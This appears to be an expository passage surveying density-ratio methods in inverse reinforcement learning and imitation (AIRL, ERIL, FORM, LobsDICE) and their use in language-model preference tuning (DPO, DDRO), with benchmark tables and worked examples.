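When transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state, AIRL recovers the true reward and value function up to constants, provided all the states are linked. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also relies on this property. The first experiments tested AIRL on random decision problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state gave a reward. With a state-only reward, AIRL recovered the true reward. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned the advantage of each action, which mixes reward with value. After the transition probabilities changed, an agent trained on this reward did only slightly better than one acting at random.

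A harder test used a simulated four-legged "ant". AIRL inferred a state reward from an ant that ran forwards, and a new agent then trained on this reward in a body with two shrunken, disabled front legs. The new agent learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs. Its mean score over five runs was 130.3, compared with 315.5 for an agent trained on the true reward. A policy copied by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which learns no transferable reward, scored −58.8. AIRL had therefore learned something about the goal that was separate from the original gait, although its reward led to less than half the score achieved with the true reward.

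The restriction to state rewards can also make imitation worse. The table shows mean scores in the original environments, with 50 demonstrations per task.

| Task | GAIL | AIRL, state–action reward | AIRL, state reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 1358.7 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1537.9 |
| Swimmer | 139.1 or more | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1642.8 | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1811.2 |

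On Swimmer, GAIL scored 140.2, so all the methods came close to the expert. On Half-Cheetah, restricting the reward to states halved AIRL's score, possibly because these simulated tasks also penalise large actions, which a state-only reward cannot represent.

### Two classifiers and an entropy bonus

Uchibe and Doya combined their ratio method with a retrained learner in 2021, under the name entropy-regularised imitation learning (ERIL). They model the expert as earning the state reward r(x), plus a bonus of 1/κ times the entropy of its policy, minus 1/η times the KL divergence of its policy from the learner's current policy. Write 1/β for the sum 1/κ + 1/η. The optimal policy then satisfies

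(1/β) ln[π_E(u|x)/π_L(u|x)] = r(x) − (1/κ) ln π_L(u|x) + γE[V(y)|x,u] − V(x).

As in the one-stage ratio method, a first classifier estimates the start-state term, which stays fixed while a second classifier learns r and V. In ERIL the second classifier also receives the actions, and its log odds have the form

ln[π_E(x)/π_L(x)] + β[r(x) + γV(y) − V(x)] − (β/κ) ln π_L(u|x).

A forward step then retrains the learner, starting from the V that the classifier has just learned, and passes an improved V to the next round.

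Two earlier methods are special cases. As κ goes to infinity, the entropy bonus and the last term disappear, which leaves the logistic-regression method with the learner's transitions as the uncontrolled sample. Setting κ = 1 and removing the start-state term and the KL penalty gives AIRL. In their benchmark experiments, Uchibe and Doya used κ = 1 and η = 10, so β/κ was 0.91 and, apart from the start-state term, the second classifier was close to AIRL's.

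### When the learner matches the expert

If the learner imitates the expert perfectly, their transitions have the same distribution, so the density ratio is 1 everywhere and the best classifier gives every transition a probability of one half. For this reason, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes GAIL's unrestricted classifier as unsuitable as a reward.

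In ERIL, the left side of the identity becomes zero, which leaves

r(x) + γE[V(y)|x,u] − V(x) = (1/κ) ln π_E(u|x).

All the information about the reward now comes from the entropy bonus. This bonus acts as a KL penalty for departing from uniformly random actions, so the uniform policy has replaced the learner as the reference. The inferred reward depends on the choice of reference, just as it depends on the choice of p in an LMDP.

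Without the entropy bonus, the right side is zero too. If all the states are linked, V and r must both be constant. The logistic-regression version of ERIL therefore infers no preferences from a perfectly matched learner.

In practice, the ratio may never reach 1, because Uchibe and Doya train the classifiers on all the learner's transitions since the first round. Suppose half of the stored transitions in the two-state world come from a random learner and half from a perfect one. In the combined sample, the learner moves to A with probability 0.61, and the logistic-regression version estimates a reward difference of 0.52. This difference falls towards zero as more good behaviour accumulates. An analyst interpreting the reward should therefore report which learner data served as the reference, or add back the log ratio between those data and a fixed baseline.

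### Benchmarks and a robot arm

Uchibe and Doya tested ERIL on six simulated movement tasks, with ten random seeds. They compared it with GAIL, three methods designed to need fewer interactions with the environment, and *behaviour cloning*, which copies the expert's actions directly. ERIL learned from fewer interactions than every other method on each task, and was consistently among the best when there were few demonstrations. Behaviour cloning came close to the expert with 25 demonstrations, so the more complicated methods helped most with small datasets.

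They also removed parts of ERIL one at a time on the Ant task. Replacing the structured log odds with an unrestricted neural network slowed early learning the most. Removing the first classifier made no significant difference, probably because the expert and the learner started in similar states.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to reach a metal can without hitting two blocks, using six joint angles and images from two cameras. A motion planner that knew the positions of the objects supplied 20 demonstrations in each of 12 configurations. The learner practised in 20 configurations, eight of which the planner had never demonstrated, and the final test used four others. Over three runs, ERIL learned fastest and reached the best final performance, while behaviour cloning did worst. Without its first classifier, ERIL also learned quickly early on but ended at about the same level as AIRL.

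Both experiments measure how well the learner imitates, which does not establish that the inferred reward is correct. ERIL also assumes that the same action has the same effect for the expert and the learner. This assumption fails when a person demonstrates a task to a humanoid robot, unless they physically guide the robot's limbs, and doing so may make their own movements unnatural. Uchibe and Doya propose a third classifier to estimate the ratio between the two bodies' transition densities.

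### People balancing poles, again

ERIL needs to know the actions, but the records of people balancing a long and a short pole don't include the forces they applied. Uchibe and Doya tried two solutions. One dropped the entropy bonus, which removed the need for actions. The other kept the bonus and used an *inverse dynamics model* to estimate the action from two successive states. The learner was trained on a simulated pole and base with known equations of motion. This time the data included people who had failed the task.

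The version without the entropy bonus predicted new transitions best for both poles. Guessing the actions gave similar results for the long pole but worse ones for the short pole. Both versions were better than generative adversarial imitation from observation (GAIfO), which uses an unrestricted classifier on pairs of states, and better than a method that classifies single states.

For participant 7, the best performer, a learner trained for the short pole predicted long-pole behaviour about as well as one trained for the long pole. The inferred rewards for the two poles were also similar for participant 7, but they differed for participant 4, who did poorly with the short pole. GAIfO and a method that copies guessed actions did not reveal this difference between the participants.

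These prediction scores come from the learner's policy, so they test the reward only indirectly. The version that predicted best is also the one whose reward would vanish if the learner matched the person perfectly. The published rewards may therefore partly reflect what the learner had not yet learned, or how much of its early behaviour remained in the stored data. The similarity between participant 7's rewards for the two poles is still informative, because both come from the same procedure, but the absolute heights of the rewards are hard to interpret.

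### Imitating from states alone

Many other methods use only the expert's states. GAIfO is the simplest, because it gives the classifier pairs (x, y) and uses the output as a reward without separating r from V. According to *TAD* (2026), the related method AMP uses pairs of states to learn what natural motion looks like, while EF-GAIfO is designed for experts and learners with different bodies and was tested on real robots. *TAD* trains robot policies from a teacher's trajectories. It holds the classifier's reward fixed while the policy learns from its latest attempts, and it warns that a classifier's accuracy and success at the task can diverge.

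*Offline* methods don't need a learner that acts. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes one such method, LobsDICE, by Kim and colleagues. It needs one recording of the expert's states and a second of transitions, of any quality, with their actions. LobsDICE estimates a weight for each transition in the second recording. The weight is how often a good imitator would make that transition divided by how often it occurs in the recording. The imitator then copies the recorded actions in proportion to these weights. The method still solves a control problem, but uses only fixed data. If the second recording contains nothing like the expert's behaviour, no weights can correct that. SMODICE, a related method, matches how often the expert visits each state instead of how often it makes each transition.

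*DexDICE* (2026) extends the offline approach to two experts whose behaviour reflects safety and performance. It trains one classifier per expert against the same unlabelled data, so the two resulting density ratios share a denominator. Dividing one ratio by the other would compare the experts directly, much as comparing two drivers' log ratios shows how their tastes differ even if p is unknown. However, *DexDICE* uses state-action pairs, so it does not apply to film.

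Sometimes even the expert's transitions are missing. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns diffusion models, which turn noise into images or other data in many steps. The expert is known only through the distribution of states at each noise level. The method trains a classifier at randomly chosen noise levels, then corrects the resulting density ratio for how often the learner visits each level. This ratio can show which states the learner should reach, but not how the expert moved between them.

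*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) replaces the classifier with energy functions learned from the expert's motion. It argues that learning a reward adversarially is unstable because the reward changes while the learner is trying to maximise it.

### The likelihood rival

Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, imitate from states by likelihood. Their method, called FORM, trains one neural network to predict the expert's next state and another to predict the learner's, both by maximum likelihood. The learner's reward for moving from x to y is

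ln π_E(y|x) − ln π_L(y|x).

This reward is the log ratio of two conditional densities, estimated separately. The networks output each density as a normalised mixture of four normal distributions, so FORM does not need to compute a normalising integral. Unlike OptV, FORM does not derive the densities from a value function, and it does not recover a lasting reward, because the reward is zero everywhere when the learner matches the expert.

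A classifier of state pairs estimates a joint density ratio, whose logarithm includes the term ln[π_E(x)/π_L(x)]. If x has an irrelevant feature that never appears in the demonstrations, this term goes to minus infinity, however well the learner moves. FORM leaves this term out by construction.

Jaegle and colleagues compared the methods on 13 simulated tasks, with 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. They gave GAIfO's classifier single states, since pairs of states did not help, possibly because the states already included velocities. They also tested a version with a gradient penalty, which limits how sharply the classifier's output can change. The table shows mean scores over three runs for five of the tasks.

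| Task | Expert | GAIfO | GAIfO with penalty | FORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Hard | 981.3 | 818.7 | 783.7 | 957.3 |
| Cheetah Run | 930.5 | 607.6 | 921.3 | 827.9 |
| Hopper Hop | 711.5 | 689.2 | 694.4 | 636.2 |
| Humanoid Stand | 905.9 | 4.9 | 856.2 | 704.6 |
| Humanoid Run | 736.6 | 0.6 | 683.4 | 691.1 |

Of the 13 tasks, the penalised classifier had the higher mean on eight and FORM on four, and they tied on one. Many of the differences were small. Likelihood therefore had no general advantage when the expert and the learner worked under the same conditions.

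The next experiment added 8 or 16 irrelevant binary digits to each state and held them fixed throughout each episode. In the demonstrations, these digits followed one of M fixed patterns, but the learner could encounter any pattern. With 8 digits and M = 10, the demonstrations contained at most 4% of the possible patterns. FORM maintained its performance in this condition, while the penalised classifier's performance dropped significantly. With 16 digits, the classifier's performance deteriorated badly even at M = 100, while FORM still did well on most tasks.

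The design suits FORM because a pattern that never changes within an episode is easy to predict from the previous state, so it has little effect on either conditional density. The setup resembles training a robot in one room and using it in another. A distraction that changed at every step, such as people walking past, would also affect the conditional densities. Jaegle and colleagues also did not test a classifier that, like ERIL's, estimates the start-state term and subtracts it. In principle, this subtraction also removes the effect of the fixed pattern if the samples overlap enough.

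FORM also has practical drawbacks. The expert model must finish training before imitation can start, and its likelihood is a poor predictor of the learner's final performance. The analyst may therefore have to run both stages to learn whether the first worked.

### Language models as transition systems

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far. Appending a token leads to exactly one new state, so the identities for policies and for state transitions are the same.

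Here p can be a *base model* and π a model tuned from it. Both models output a probability for every possible next token. An observer with access to these probabilities can calculate the exact log ratio for any text, without a classifier or an uncontrolled sample.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. They then tune the language model to maximise the predicted reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the base model. Write R for the reward of a complete response and w for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/β in the notation used for LMDPs. With γ = 1, the ratio identity for a single token is

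w ln[π(y|x)/p(y|x)] = r(x) + V(y) − V(x).

Adding this over all the tokens of a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves

R = w ln[π(response|prompt)/p(response|prompt)] + V(prompt).

The last term equals w ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(R/w) over the base model's responses. Z is the normalising integral again, now written as a sum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, too many to compute Z exactly. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) prints the optimal model with a minus sign in front of the reward, which would be correct only for a cost.

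Rafailov and colleagues used this relation in 2023 to create direct preference optimisation (DPO). They assumed the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a person prefers one response to another with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the first response's reward minus the second's. Both responses have the same prompt, so V(prompt) cancels from d. DPO can therefore express the reward as a log ratio and maximise the likelihood of people's choices by adjusting the language model directly, with no separate reward model or normalising sum.

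### What the implied reward reveals

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues applied the relation to single tokens. To see how to read the result, suppose the base model starts with token A or B, each with probability 1/2. After B, the response ends. After A, the model adds C or D, each with probability 1/2. The response AC earns a reward of 1, the other responses earn 0, and w = 1.

The optimal tuned model starts with A with probability 0.650 and then chooses C with probability 0.731. The log ratios are 0.263 for A and 0.380 for C. They sum to 0.643, which is the reward of 1 minus the V(prompt) of 0.357. A has a positive log ratio, although it earns no reward itself, because it makes the reward for AC more likely. A developer who gave a bonus of 0.5 for A and subtracted 0.5 from both continuations of A would get the same model. The log ratios of single tokens therefore show how the expected outcome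 changes during a response, but not where the developer placed the rewards.

Comparisons between complete responses to the same prompt are more reliable. If tuning reached the optimum of this objective, the difference between two responses' log ratios, multiplied by w, equals the difference in their rewards. Comparing responses to different prompts also requires V(prompt), and the scale of the reward is unknown without w. Tendencies the base model already had, such as writing grammatical sentences, largely cancel out of the ratio.

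The observer also cannot use the ratio to check whether the developer trained the model this way. The additivity test requires two start states that lead to the same end states, but in text each state has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token. The observer therefore cannot run the test, and every tuned model is exactly optimal for some reward.

A model that simply imitates approved responses illustrates the problem. Suppose people label the base model's responses as approved or rejected, and the developer trains a new model to reproduce the distribution of approved ones. By Bayes' rule, its log ratio to the base model is

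ln Pr(approved|prompt, response) − ln Pr(approved|prompt).

With w = 1, the implied reward is the logarithm of the approval rate plus a constant for each prompt. A response that 90% of raters approve has an implied reward 0.69 higher than a response to the same prompt that 45% approve, although the training used no numerical reward. As with the Reversi winners, selecting successful examples produces the same pattern that an agent pursuing success would produce.

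### Direct density-ratio optimisation

Higuchi and Suzuki explicitly target this distribution of approved responses. They point out that if people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO may fail to converge to what people prefer, even with unlimited data. Their method, DDRO, needs only unpaired sets of approved and rejected responses.

Write p₊ for the distribution of approved responses, p₋ for that of rejected ones, and t for the proportion of the base model's responses that people approve. The base model is then a mixture, p = tp₊ + (1 − t)p₋. Rearranging gives

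p₋/p₊ = [p/p₊ − t]/(1 − t).

DDRO replaces p₊ on the right with the model under training and fits the resulting ratio to the two collections by logistic regression. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the trained model equals p₊. Higuchi and Suzuki report that DDRO matched or surpassed KTO and BCO, two other methods for unpaired data, on many benchmarks. They also report that DDRO nearly matched or outperformed DPO, even though they had broken up the pairs.

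Statistical consistency here means convergence to p₊, which is a modest goal. A model that reaches p₊ still produces bad responses, but less often than the base model. If people approve half of the base model's responses, and approve a particular response 10% of the time, the new model gives that response a fifth of its original probability.

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, examine how DDRO training can become unstable. People may almost never approve the kinds of responses that appear in the rejected set, so p₋/p₊ can be very large. Higuchi and Suzuki's implementation controls this by transforming the loss, but Takahashi and colleagues note that the convergence guarantee does not cover the transformed loss.

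They propose estimating p₊/p instead. Because p contains a share t of p₊, this ratio cannot exceed 1/t. The base model is itself the mixture, so multiplying the ratio by p gives the desired model, without the conversion back to a plain ratio that inverse reinforcement learning requires. The bound also limits the influence of each training example. With t = 0.5, training stops raising the probability of an approved response once it reaches twice its value under the base model.

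Takahashi and colleagues report that the method was effective in experiments with the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model families. They also prove a much tighter error bound than DDRO's. The denominator of DDRO's bound contains the square of the smallest probability of any approved response, which contributes a factor of about 10⁶⁰ for a response of 100 tokens with probability 0.5 each. However, both bounds apply to squared errors in the probabilities of whole responses. For long responses, these probabilities are so small that the squared error is tiny even for a poor model, so we can infer little from either bound about the accuracy of the log ratio or the implied reward.

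Both methods also assume that t is the same for every prompt. Suppose the analyst sets t to 0.5, but people approve only 10% of the base model's answers to hard questions. The best answers to those questions should become up to ten times as likely as under the base model, but the bounded ratio allows at most a factor of two. The implied reward would understate how strongly people prefer good answers on prompts where good answers are rare.
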